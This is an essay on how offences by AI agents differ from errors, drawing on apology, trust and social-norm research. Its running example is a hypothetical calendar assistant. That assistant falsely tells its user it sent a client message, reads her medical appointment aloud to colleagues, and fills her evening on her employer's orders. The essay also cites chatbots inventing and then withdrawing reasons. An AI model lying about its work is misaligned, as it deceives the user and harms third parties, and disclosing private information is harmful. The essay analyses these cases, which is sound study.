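# Social norm violations, intentional unethical actions and conflicting goals: the offences an AI agent might need to recognise

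## What an offence is and where the three kinds come from

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for someone, such as a robot, a chatbot or a software assistant with access to tools like email and a calendar. Its user is the person it works for or deals with directly. An agent can wrong or upset its user by malfunctioning, but it can also do so while working as designed. Researchers who study how AI systems apologise use the term "offence" for conduct of either kind that calls for an apology. *AI Apology*, a review of this research by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), gives three examples of offences that need not be errors: social norm violations, intentional unethical actions and conflicting goals.

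A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. A moral wrong is wrong because of what it does to someone, even if local custom or authority allows it. It becomes an intentional unethical action when the agent chose it as an end or as a means to one, rather than merely causing it. The agent's goal conflicts with the user's when no available action fully serves both.

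An assistant that manages one person's calendar can commit all three kinds of offence, and it can also make plain errors. Entering a project meeting under the wrong date is an error, a failure to do what it intended or was designed to do. During another meeting, someone asks it over the loudspeaker what comes next, and it reads out the user's medical appointment in front of her colleagues. This breaches a social norm, even though the time and clinic are correct. Later she asks whether it has warned a client about a delay, and it says the message has gone out, although the record it has just checked shows that it sent nothing. This is an intentional unethical action if the assistant chose the false answer rather than garbling a true one. The assistant also fills her free evening with a call because her employer told it to favour meetings. This offence comes from conflicting goals, since the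 assistant did exactly as instructed, but the instructions came from her employer rather than from her.

### The elements of an apology

People apologise for offences, so an account of apology has to include some account of offence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* describes apologising as declaring regret, remorse or sorrow for having "insulted, failed, injured, harmed or wronged" another. Failing someone is only one of the offences on that list, and others don't require incompetence, since a person can deliver an insult competently.

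Harland and colleagues break an apology into five elements: an offender, a recipient, an offence, an interaction and an outcome. They take the first four from the literature on human apology and add the outcome. In their example, Taylor, a café server, glances at a phone, tips the tray and spills hot coffee over the book that Ashley, a customer, is reading. Taylor is the offender, Ashley the recipient and the spill the offence. The interaction is everything Taylor then says and does about it, such as admitting to looking at the phone and offering to replace the book. The outcome can be affective (Ashley feels better), regulatory (Taylor regains some standing as a person who knows how to behave) or informative (Ashley learns why it happened and what to expect next time), and these often occur together.

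The review applies this to machines by treating the AI system as the offender and the user as the recipient. This rests on an idea from the 1990s, known as "computers are social actors", that people unconsciously apply to technology the social scripts they use with one another. Harland and colleagues treat the idea as a working premise and use it as a baseline from which to look for differences.

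The review defines an offence as a misalignment between system and user that gives rise to a relationship of offender and victim. Misalignment here means conduct out of line with what the offended party wants or may expect. This condition is very broad, because users sometimes want unreasonable things, and an assistant that declines to forge a signature is out of line with what its user wants. Only the second condition, that one party has wronged the other, narrows the definition. How much it does so is open to dispute, because the review also counts disagreement, incapacity and mere inconvenience as forms of offence.

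The offended party is usually the user, but not always. Harland and colleagues allow that the recipient of an apology may be only a representative of the victim, and that the system which apologises may be a proxy for the real offender. In the calendar example, the client who never got the message has suffered from the false report as much as the user has, and may never deal with the assistant. In the case of the lost evening, the assistant may be a proxy for the employer, who wrote the instruction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the strictest philosophical account, Nick Smith's, on which only those causally responsible for an offence have the standing to apologise for it. The assistant has some causal part because it made the booking, but an apology from it alone would leave out the employer, who decided that evenings could be booked.

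A more basic doubt is whether software can be an offender at all. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots built on large language models cannot genuinely apologise. In its view, an apology is something a speaker does, like an umpire calling a play, and it requires first-person attitudes that a chatbot does not acquire by echoing first-person sentences. The paper acknowledges that other philosophers credit language models with something like beliefs, but replies that even real beliefs would at most make a chatbot capable of assertion, which is a different act. Even if this is right, the colleagues have still heard about the clinic and the client is still waiting, so the agent still has something to notice and put right. The argument does cast doubt on whether an agent's offence can be called "intentional", since an agent with no intentions could not choose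 a wrong as a means to anything.

### Four capabilities, and why a complaint can replace one of them

According to Harland and colleagues, an agent needs four capabilities to apologise without being prompted. Detection is noticing that an offence has occurred, which they think requires the agent to be continuously aware of itself, the user and their shared surroundings. Attribution is establishing that the agent's conduct caused the offence and that the agent can answer for it. These are separate tests because an agent may have caused something it neither understood nor controlled. Explanation is giving an account of the decision that led to the offence that shows where the agent's reasoning departed from what the user needed. Adaptation is changing its later behaviour to repair the damage or avoid repeating the offence.

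In the medical appointment example, the assistant would have to notice that something went wrong when it spoke (detection), work out that reading the entry aloud was the cause rather than, say, a colleague's remark a second later (attribution), trace the fault to a rule that treats every calendar entry as fit to read aloud (explanation), and stop reading out entries like this one when other people are present (adaptation).

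Harland and colleagues number detection zero and the other capabilities one to three, because an agent does not need detection if somebody tells it about the offence. If the user says "you should not have read that out", the agent needs only attribution, explanation and adaptation to apologise.

Magnus and colleagues recorded an example of the shortcut, which can easily lead a chatbot to accept too much. In October 2024, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost $130. The chatbot replied that it was really sorry, sympathised over the money, and asked what the topic had been. It was right to treat the complaint as a sign of an offence, but it apologised before it knew which answer was at issue or whether that answer had caused the loss. Harland and colleagues saw the same tendency in the chatbots of their period, which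 readily conceded a point when corrected but could not check whether the correction was true.

A chatbot can also lack the ability to explain itself without this being obvious, because fluent wording is poor evidence of the capability behind it. In another exchange that Magnus and colleagues reproduce, from November 2024, a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model why it could not supply links to its sources. The chatbot cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse particular sites. When the user objected that this made no sense, it withdrew both reasons, attributed the problem to its training data and instructions, and apologised again.

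The shortcut also depends on the user knowing about the offence and being willing to mention it. If the assistant gives a wrong date, people turn up on the wrong day and complain. If it reveals a user's appointment to the other people in the room, she may prefer to say nothing in front of them. If it falsely claims to have sent a message to a client, she has no reason to complain until the client does. She may also blame the lost evening on a busy week. Complaints are therefore most reliable for plain errors and least reliable for lies, where concealment is part of the offence. For this reason, detection deserves attention even though it is numbered zero.

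### One sentence in a review of 85 works

The three kinds come from a single sentence in the review's discussion of detection. Harland and colleagues argue there that noticing an offence differs from noticing an error, since offences include a broad range of misalignments, "such as" these three. For social norm violations they cite Cahya and Giuliani (2021), who included them in a classification of robot errors, and Tewari and Lindgren (2022), who wrote about breakdowns in conversation. For intentional unethical actions they cite Rogers and colleagues (2023), who studied lying, and related studies of unethical behaviour by Schelble and colleagues (2022) and Textor and colleagues (2022). For conflicting goals they cite Babel and colleagues (2022), who worked on cleaning robots, and again Tewari and Lindgren, who list both ignorance of social norms and conflicting goals as causes of breakdown.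 These descriptions of the experiments follow the review's account.

The words "such as" show that the three kinds are examples, not a complete list. Elsewhere in the review, Harland and colleagues give a longer list of offences that includes misunderstanding and incapacity. For example, an assistant that causes the user to miss a dinner because it cannot read a scanned invitation has offended through incapacity, which fits none of the three kinds.

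The reliability of the examples depends partly on how the researchers gathered their material. Between January 2023 and January 2024, they searched five databases for academic work in English from 2020 to 2023, pairing words such as "apology" and "sorry" with words such as "robot", "agent" and "artificial intelligence". They then followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new. They included only works about apologies that an AI system offers for an offence. This left 85 works: 46 journal articles, 29 conference papers, six preprints, three theses and a book chapter. About a fifth had appeared in marketing and hospitality venues.

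The search was for apologies, so it could find an offence only if someone had studied an apology for it. It excluded work on deceptive or rule-breaking systems in which no one apologises, even if that work might reveal a lot about intentional wrongs. The sample is good for learning how people receive apologies, but much weaker for learning the range of ways agents offend them.

Of the 85 works, 66 (78 per cent) were studies with human participants, and only two counted as technical. One was a simulated warehouse for running further experiments. The other was Harland and colleagues' own algorithm, which they tried on simulated users in a simple environment and describe as the earliest attempt they found at an autonomous apology. The studies with people mainly examined how participants respond to an apology for an offence that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Most of the work on physical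 robots used videos, written scenarios or on-screen simulations. The few studies that put a live robot in front of people either ran a fixed script or had a hidden human operator control the robot, which is known as a Wizard of Oz study.

Scripts are useful for testing whether "I'm sorry" works better with an explanation, since every participant has to get the same treatment. They can't show whether a robot can tell that it has offended, because the experimenter has told it when to speak. Harland and colleagues warn that scripted robots appear more aware than real ones were, and that the scripted offences may poorly represent what users actually meet. They call the difference between what systems express and what they can do a "capability gap". Their measure of that gap applies to the systems of 2020 to 2023.

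### Three grounds of trust

Repairing trust was the most common aim in the studies the review covers, and researchers often sort offences by the kind of trust they damage. This scheme draws on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being predictable is not enough to earn this trust. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust him with it. An assistant that reliably gives away its user's free evenings would also be predictable without being trusted.

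Trustworthiness, for Mayer and colleagues, rests mainly on three grounds:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets someone be effective in a particular domain. It does not travel well: an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to telephone an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the perception that the trusted party keeps to a set of principles which the one who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not qualify, since a person may be consistently self-serving.

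All three are matters of degree and perception, and they can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee assessing a possible mentor. The mentor may know the company well and have a reputation for integrity but feel no attachment to the employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A well-meaning mentor without ability could damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people about the mistake. Mayer and colleagues also consider a capable manager who is generous to one favourite but whose dealings with everyone else are questionable, and leave open whether the favourite will trust him. She may see no reason to doubt him, or she may wonder how long it will be before he treats her like the others.

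The calendar cases damage different grounds for trust. A wrong date gives the user reason to doubt the assistant's ability, at least with dates. A false report about the message gives her reason to doubt its integrity, and therefore everything else it tells her. The booked evening casts doubt on its benevolence, because it suggests that the assistant is working for somebody else. Reading out the appointment is harder to classify. She may doubt the assistant's ability, thinking it too crude to know better, or she may think it does not care how she looks in front of her colleagues.

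Harland and colleagues shift the meanings a little when they apply the scheme to AI systems. In their version, ability violations come from the system's limitations, integrity violations make it appear indifferent to the user, and benevolence violations make it appear malicious. The 1995 sense of integrity is more useful for agents that deceive. An assistant that covers up an unsent message may appear to care what its user thinks of it, but the user would object to the principle it seems to be acting on.

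The scheme may not apply to software. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and users disagree about whether machines do. One study in the review suggests that people generally don't perceive integrity violations in robots and instead attribute failures to incompetence. If so, the same false report may damage different grounds for trust in different users. A user who takes it for a software fault will think less of the assistant's ability and perhaps double-check its messages for a week, while one who takes it for a lie has no obvious reason to check only its messages.

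## How an offence differs from an error

The best-known way of sorting errors comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human Error* (1990) was about people. Harland and colleagues summarise his four types. A slip is an intended action performed wrongly, and a lapse is an intended action that someone omits or leaves half done. A mistake is an action that goes as planned, but the plan is wrong. A violation also goes as planned, but the person breaks a rule on purpose.

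The calendar assistant makes a slip if it means to enter 14 May but enters 15 May, and it has a lapse if it forgets to send a reminder. It makes a mistake if it books a room in Leeds because it wrongly believes the team works there. It commits a violation if it knowingly books over a slot it has been told to leave alone.

The result alone often doesn't show which type has occurred. In an example from *Reducing number entry errors*, a wrong figure in an expenses spreadsheet may come from pressing the wrong key (a slip), picking up the wrong receipts (a mistake) or wanting to claim more money (a violation). A computer is unlikely to detect the inflated claim except by flagging an unusual pattern.

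Writers who borrow from Reason disagree about how much the word "error" covers. According to *What do family physicians consider an error*, Reason originally used it only for a planned action that does not go as intended, while the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err is Human* extended it to the use of a wrong plan. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* separates violations from errors because violations are deliberate. If an error is a failure to do what the agent intended or was designed to do, slips and lapses clearly qualify, and so does a mistake that defeats the agent's own aim. A violation is harder to classify under this definition, because the agent does what it intended but not what its designer wanted.

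None of the four types fits the medical appointment well. When someone asked what came next, the assistant meant to read out the next entry and did so accurately. It broke none of its rules. The plan served the user badly, but it achieved the assistant's aim of answering the question, so it was a mistake only if the assistant also aimed to spare her embarrassment.

### What the system was meant to do and what it should have done

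Reason's scheme has a single actor. Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, consider this inadequate for robots, since a designer and a user also contribute to what goes wrong. They use "failure" for any action that causes a loss of trust. They then ask whether the system or person was meant to act that way and whether, in retrospect, it should have. This gives four types:

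- In a design failure, the system does what its makers built it to do, but in retrospect it should not. For example, people rarely use one of its functions because the command is less intuitive than the designer thought.
- In a system failure, the system does not do what its makers built it to do. A robot stops in the middle of a room for no reason, or abandons a scan because its scanner has broken.
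- In an expectation failure, the system does what it should, but the user expected something else. A user sends a robot to another room, and it first turns on the spot to work out where it is, which puzzles the user.
- In a user failure, the person does something they are not supposed to do, either deliberately (shoving the robot) or unintentionally (standing in its way).

Only a system failure is an error by the agent. Design and expectation failures damage trust, sometimes considerably, even though the system works as built. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a mobile robot that spent a total of just over a year in a care home, with no technician on site. They rated each failure's impact on trust from 1 to 4, where 4 means people may stop using the robot. They gave hardware and software failures a 3, and cases where the robot did something its users did not expect a 4.

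They admit that some of the scores are informed guesses, and their own example shows how hard it is to tell the types of failure apart. One participant called the robot "stupid" because it would "start talking to a wall". They count this as an expectation failure, but it looks like a system failure by their definitions, because a misclassification caused it and the robot was presumably not designed to talk to walls.

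In this scheme, the wrong date is a system failure and reading the medical appointment is a design failure. The booked evening is harder to classify. The user's employer would say the assistant should keep booking evenings, which would make this an expectation failure, but the user would say it should never have started, which would make it a design failure. To classify it, someone must first decide whose standards determine what the assistant should do.

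The false report about the client's message fits the scheme even less well, because the scheme covers intentional misconduct by users but not by systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that robots do not intend their behaviour as humans do. If the assistant's makers wanted it to be honest, the scheme would put its lie in the same category as a broken scanner.

### The four combinations

An action can be an error, an offence, both or neither. The calendar assistant can act in all four ways.

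| | Offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | It enters the project meeting under the wrong date, and people turn up on the wrong day. | It enters the wrong date but corrects it before anyone looks at the calendar. |
| **No error** | It accurately reads out the user's medical appointment in front of her colleagues. It fills her free evening with a call, as her employer instructed. | It enters the medical appointment correctly and keeps it private. |

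The false report is an offence. It is also an error if judged by what the assistant's makers wanted, but not if judged by what the assistant chose to do. The distinction matters for errors like the corrected date, which affected nobody. An agent that treated every error as an offence would keep apologising for them.

### The argument that error detection is not enough

Harland and colleagues do not set out in full why noticing an offence differs from noticing an error. The argument runs as follows:

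1. Error detection compares what happened with what the agent was meant to do.
2. In some offences, what happened is exactly what the agent was meant to do.
3. Error detection therefore misses those offences.

The description of error detection matches common practice. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that detecting a failure usually requires a formal definition of what counts as one. In model checking, for example, engineers express a desirable property in logic, and a program checks that it holds on every path the system could take from its starting state. Engineers could use this to show that the assistant never reads out an entry from the wrong day. As Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge, this approach can find only violations of specified properties, so the proof would not cover who else is in the room unless somebody had written a property about that.

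They suggest supplementing it with anomaly detection, which looks for departures from a system's normal behaviour without needing a definition of the failure. This could catch some offences that a specification omits, but probably not this one, because an assistant that always reads out the next entry on request is behaving normally when it reads out a medical appointment.

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* shows that an offence does not require a malfunction. In the experiment, 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that, depending on the condition, cheated, cursed, insulted the player or merely stretched its hand. Players reacted with strong emotion to the cheating, cursing and insults, even though the robot was doing what the experimenters wanted. The case is unusual, since the makers of a calendar assistant, for example, don't want it to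 offend anyone.

The argument is weakest in its use of the phrase "meant to do", which must have the same sense throughout. The phrase could mean what the agent's plan or specification contains. In that sense the argument works for the medical appointment, because the assistant followed its specification and would pass a check against it. But the phrase could also mean what the makers would have wanted if they had thought about the situation. Nobody meant the assistant to embarrass its user, so in that sense it did depart from what it was meant to do. An error detector can't use this second standard, however, because nobody has written it down. The argument therefore holds for the specifications that agents have now, though one could object that those specifications are merely unfinished.

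### Would a complete specification make every offence an error?

If the specification included all of the user's norms, such as not mentioning her health in front of others, not lying to her and leaving her evenings free, every offence would break a requirement. It would therefore count as an error, and ordinary error detection could find it.

Robotics researchers' use of the word "error" seems to support this view. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) examined 201 videos of people interacting with robots, including a robot bartender and a robot that asked pedestrians for directions. They divided "error situations" into technical failures and social norm violations, and noted that norm violations often come from planning failures, where a robot correctly carries out an inappropriate action. For instance,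 one robot asked for directions again after a person had given them correctly and it had acknowledged them.

*To Err is Robot* (Mirnig and colleagues) calls the same two classes kinds of "robot errors". Harland and colleagues cite *Appropriate Robot Reactions to Erroneous Situations in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Cahya and Giuliani, 2021) for norm violations, but that paper too classes them as error situations, which is awkward for the claim that these offences need not be errors.

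The repeated request for directions was an error, because the robot was supposed to use the answer it had received. But Giuliani and colleagues use "error situation" broadly, for problems in an interaction such as long pauses, repetitions and misunderstandings. Their examples also include a robot that does not look at the person it is talking to, though if nobody built it to make eye contact, it may have worked as designed. The term therefore covers problems between a person and a robot whether or not the robot departed from its design. Cahya and Giuliani distinguish norm violations from planning errors, and their participants rated a robot's recovery attempts lower after norm violations.

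Another problem with the objection is that the agent has to notice an offence when it happens, whereas people recognise a design failure in retrospect, often because somebody has complained. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system conforms to its requirements, from validation, which checks that it meets the needs of the people it is for. They need both because requirements can be incomplete or wrong. After a complaint, the makers can add a rule against reading out medical entries in front of other people, and any later breach will be an error. The same conduct may not have been an error before the rule, though it affected the user in the same way, so an agent that relied on error detection alone would have missed the original offence.

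Even a complete specification would not remove conflicts between people. The employer wants the evening filled and the user wants it free, so the specification has to put one of them first. If it ranks the employer's preference higher, an assistant that follows it perfectly will still fill the user's evening, even though the specification includes her preference too.

In *Reconciliation*, Bovens (2021) describes a similar case between people, in which a parent misses an appointment because their child has suddenly fallen ill. The parent made the right choice but still owes the other person an explanation, and perhaps compensation if the missed appointment caused a loss. Bovens cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that moral conflicts are not "soluble without remainder". Since the parent did nothing wrong, he also wonders whether they owe an apology or only an expression of regret.

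Defenders of the objection could use that doubt to argue that a specification with the right priorities would disappoint some people but wrong nobody, leaving no offence. This argument depends on the priorities being fair, which a user who never agreed to put her employer first has reason to dispute. The objection is therefore strongest for settled norms that are easy to write down, and weakest where people disagree about whose wishes should count.

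### What an offended person responds to

Detecting an error means comparing conduct with a plan, but an offended person also cares about why the offender acted. In "On Face-Work" (1955), an essay about how people protect the image they present to others, the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three levels of responsibility for an offence. Someone may offend unwittingly, and would have avoided the act had they foreseen its effect. They may act maliciously, intending an insult. Or the offence may be incidental, a by-product they could anticipate and accepted without spite for the sake of something else.

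Reading out the medical appointment looks unwitting. Booking the evening looks incidental if the assistant had any record that the user wanted it free. The false report is also incidental, rather than malicious, if the assistant lied to cover an omission and had no wish to hurt her. The user can therefore have more reason to blame the assistant for one offence than for another, even if it carried out both equally accurately.

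In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility. If the assistant says that it meant to enter 14 May, it is offering an excuse. If it says that the employer told it to fill the evening, it may be claiming that the instruction made the booking right (a justification) or that it had no choice (an excuse). Evidence of an error can support an excuse. If the user learns instead that the assistant worked as designed, a malfunction can no longer be the excuse, and the user may become more offended.

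In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that people respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference they see in how others treat them, as well as to the injury itself. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. An excuse works by changing your view of the will behind the act. Strawson contrasted these reactions with an "objective" attitude, in which we set resentment aside and see someone as a case to manage or treat.

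Software may have no will of this kind, but users can still react as though it does, and its design may affect whether they do. In IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, researchers describing their own study report that expressive cues appear to make people see a humanoid robot's mistake as a social violation, like those between people, rather than a technical malfunction. A motionless robot's error looks mechanical by comparison. If this also applies to software assistants, the same wrong date might seem like a glitch in a plain calendar but like carelessness in an assistant with a friendly face and voice. The study concerned mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about offences in which the system worked as designed.

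Philosophers disagree about whether someone can owe an apology for a blameless act. Marks (2000), in *Apt Apologies*, thinks they can. He argues that if your remark accidentally hurts someone, it isn't enough to say you are sorry that they were put off by it, since this hints that they are to blame for being sensitive. He recalls telling his chemistry teacher that a test tube had broken, and the teacher replying that Marks had broken it. He suggests that taking responsibility in this way makes people more alert to the unintended effects of their actions.

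Bovens takes a stricter view. He thinks that if a doctor chooses the treatment that all the evidence favours and the patient dies from an unforeseeable allergic reaction, the doctor may be sorry about what happened but owes no apology for the decision. In the medical appointment example, the effect was foreseeable, because anyone building a calendar that speaks can expect other people to be in the room. Somebody therefore owes the user an apology on either view, although it may be the makers rather than the assistant.

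### Being offended and being wronged

The user's feelings don't settle whether anyone has wronged her. Joel Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985), which asks when the law may prohibit offensive conduct, separates two senses of offence. In the broad sense, offence covers a range of disliked states of mind, such as disgust, embarrassment and annoyance. In the strict sense, the offended person also blames this state, perhaps mistakenly, on somebody's wrongful conduct and resents them for it.

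Suppose the user, who is well, asks the assistant to tell a client that she is ill, and the assistant refuses. She may feel insulted and resent the refusal, but the assistant has not wronged her. If it treated her displeasure as proof of an offence, it would apologise, and if it then changed its behaviour to avoid offending her again, it would learn to lie to her clients.

People can also agree that someone is offended while disagreeing about whether anyone did wrong. Bovens discusses the Danish newspaper editor who published cartoons of Muhammad. The editor apologised for hurting Muslims' feelings but not for publishing the cartoons, which he said press freedom protected. Many Muslims rejected the apology, and Bovens presumes they did so because the editor regretted the result while denying that he was at fault. An agent that tells its user it is sorry she feels upset is making the same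 limited admission. This may be appropriate if the agent has refused to lie for her, but it would be evasive if the agent has read out her medical appointment.

Conversely, Feinberg held that a person can be wronged without feeling wronged. Suppose that a minute after the assistant's false report about the client's message, an automatic process unknown to the assistant sends the message. The client gets the warning in time, and the user never learns that the assistant lied to her.

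In a more extreme example from Bovens, a doctor maliciously gives a patient what the doctor believes is an overdose, to free up space on the ward, but the dose unexpectedly cures the patient. Bovens asks what making amends could mean here, since the act was far worse than its effect. He suggests distinguishing amends that repair harm from amends that show the victim the respect the offender failed to show. The assistant has no harm to repair, but it did treat its user as someone it could mislead. Neither the delivered message nor the user's reaction would reveal this, so someone would have to compare what the assistant told her with what its record showed at the time.

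## Breaches of social norms

Of the calendar assistant's offences, reading out the medical appointment depends most on who else was present and what they found acceptable. It would have been harmless if the user had been alone, and in some offices nobody would have minded it even in a full room. To say what the assistant breached, we need to define social norms and distinguish them from the habits, conventions and moral rules that people also call norms.

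### Bicchieri's definition

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), defines social norms through people's beliefs and preferences rather than through their behaviour. Take a rule of behaviour and a type of situation. The rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

1. Contingency: each of these people knows that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
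2. Conditional preference: each of them prefers to follow the rule in such situations, provided that
   - (a) she believes that enough other people follow it (empirical expectations), and
   - (b) she believes that enough other people expect her to follow it (normative expectations). Some people need more than this, and follow the rule only if they believe that the others also want them to and may reward or punish them.

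The threshold for "enough" varies from person to person, and what matters is whether each person thinks the others have reached hers. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes (a) as a first-order belief, about what people will do, and (b) as a second-order belief, about what people think ought to be done.

In the user's office, the rule might be that nobody mentions a colleague's health in front of others unless she has raised it herself. The situation is any conversation at work that other colleagues can hear. A colleague who knows about the appointment meets the contingency condition if he knows that people there keep quiet about such things. He has the empirical expectation if, in years of meetings, he has hardly ever heard anyone bring up another person's health. He has the normative expectation if he believes the others would think badly of him for doing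 so. His preference is conditional if he would stop holding back after moving to a team that discusses hospital visits over coffee. If enough people in the office meet these conditions, the rule is a social norm there and the assistant breached it.

The assistant can break this norm without having beliefs or preferences of its own. The norm exists because of what the people in the office believe and prefer, and a newcomer who has never heard of it can still break it. The definition also helps to identify what went wrong. The assistant may have had no such rule, or it may have had the rule but treated the situation as private because it could not tell that colleagues were listening. It may also have had the rule and detected the colleagues, but given priority to answering the question. The user would be equally embarrassed in each case, but the assistant's makers would have to fix different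 things.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. Her standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two colleagues each know something about the other's health. Sharing it is mildly rewarding, since it makes a good story or explains a missed deadline, but each loses more when the other tells. With Bicchieri's payoffs, both get 3 if they keep quiet and 1 if they both tell. If only one tells, that person gets 4 and the other 0. Each does better by telling, whatever the other does, so two narrowly self-interested people both tell and get 1 each.

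Someone who follows a norm of discretion ranks the outcomes differently. She most prefers that both keep quiet, then that both tell, then that she alone tells, and last that she keeps quiet while the other tells. Her best reply is now to do whatever the other person does. The dilemma has become a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one people reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

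A follower seldom knows whether she is dealing with another follower, so she has to estimate the odds. With illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for her four outcomes, she does better to keep quiet only when she thinks the other person is more likely than not to do the same. A few betrayals can push her estimate below that point. Bicchieri uses this to explain why cooperation in repeated experiments commonly starts high and drops steeply once some players defect. An assistant that kept reading out private entries might therefore do damage beyond the embarrassment, by making discretion look less common than it was. That would happen only if colleagues counted the assistant among those whose behaviour they track, and they may well not.

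Bicchieri thinks it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer, but reasonable to resent the seller if he should have known about the defect. For her, resentment presupposes that somebody has disappointed an expectation we regard as legitimate. On this view, the user can reasonably resent the assistant's makers, who could have foreseen her embarrassment. Resenting the assistant itself would make sense only if people can legitimately expect things of software, and the definition doesn't settle whether they can.

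### Habits, conventions and moral rules

The second condition separates social norms from other regularities. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but Bicchieri points out that she would wear hers whatever anyone else did, because it is cold. Wearing a coat is therefore a shared habit. People adopt a fashion, however, only if they think others have. Most women in the 1960s would not have worn a miniskirt unless they thought it was now "in", but those who kept wearing long skirts did not expect to be blamed for it. Bicchieri calls such patterns descriptive norms.

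Conventions are descriptive norms that have become stable because they help people coordinate. A trader on the floor of a stock exchange signals with her fingers how many shares she wants. If she doesn't, nobody condemns her, but she loses the trade because nobody understands her. Moral rules are at the other extreme. Bicchieri has her own reasons not to kill people she dislikes, and she would still have those reasons in a place without laws where others killed freely.

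| Kind of rule | Would people drop it if others did? | Do they follow it because others think they ought to? | How the calendar assistant might break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | No | No | It books a call at ten, when the user always takes a walk. |
| Fashion | Yes | No | It signs her messages in a style that everyone else gave up years ago. |
| Convention | Yes | Not usually; they want to coordinate | It writes 5 June as "6/5" in an office that puts the day first. |
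| Social norm | Yes | Yes | It reads out her appointment in front of colleagues. |
| Moral rule | No, at least in principle | No | It tells her it has sent a message that it never sent. |

The rows overlap somewhat. Bicchieri lists rules of etiquette and traffic rules as conventions because people rarely give up much by following them. Yet people take offence at bad manners in a way they don't at a wrongly formatted date. Her account allows for this, since she holds that people's attitudes to a rule determine what kind of rule it is. For office workers, dressing down on Fridays may be an optional fashion, whereas a Los Angeles gang may punish members who break its dress code. Similarly, greeting people before asking them for something may be only a convention in one office but an obligation in another.

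This affects how we describe AI agents, because many of their breaches are minor lapses in manners that involve no real conflict of interest. A looser definition, which requires only shared expectations, covers these lapses as well as breaches of norms that meet Bicchieri's stricter test. It is therefore more useful for helping an agent avoid giving offence.

The boundary between social norms and moral rules can also shift from person to person. Bicchieri concedes that even a commitment to the sanctity of life may give way where murder is a daily event, and cites testimony from concentration camp survivors. Conversely, the user may think that disclosing someone's health information is wrong whatever the rest of her office does, which makes the rule against it a moral one for her, even if it is only a social norm for her colleague. They could agree that the assistant should have kept quiet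 but disagree about whether it broke a moral rule or a social norm.

### Tests for telling morality from convention

Psychologists have tried to draw this boundary by experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces the modern debate to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators, known as social domain theorists. They described misdeeds to children, such as hitting another child or speaking in class without raising a hand, and then put four kinds of question to them:

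- Would it still be wrong if someone in authority, such as the teacher, allowed it?
- Would it still be wrong in another school or another country?
- How serious is it?
- Why is it wrong?

Even young children tended to say that hitting is serious, and that it is wrong everywhere, even if a teacher permits it, because it hurts someone. They thought speaking out of turn was less serious and wrong only where a rule forbade it, and their reason was the rule itself or the need for order. Because these answers occurred together, Turiel and his collaborators concluded that people recognise two distinct domains of rules, moral and conventional.

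The questions give mixed answers for the medical appointment. If the manager announced that the assistant may read out any entry, the user would still have a complaint, which is the moral pattern. (If she gave permission herself, nobody would have wronged her, because the rule protects her and she can waive it.) But if her team talked freely about their health, reading out the entry would break no rule, which is the conventional pattern. How serious the breach is depends on whether she is seeing a dentist or an oncologist. Asked why it was wrong, she might mention her embarrassment, or the chance that her boss will now pass her over for a long project. These are harms, but only because of how people in that office regard illness.

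*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) found similar splits in cases that don't involve machines. The study told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that had no victim, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with the national flag and a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Students at elite universities mostly regarded these as matters of convention or personal preference, while most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral wrongs. Among those who condemned them, emotional reactions predicted the judgment better than beliefs about harm did. This suggests that some people consider a rule moral for reasons other than harm, and that the students whom psychologists most often recruit may be unusual.

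People also judge some breaches of etiquette the way they judge moral violations. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols described a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking from it. Participants thought this was more serious than an ordinary lapse of manners, and were less willing to accept the host's permission as an excuse. Disgust seems to explain these judgments, since nobody is hurt.

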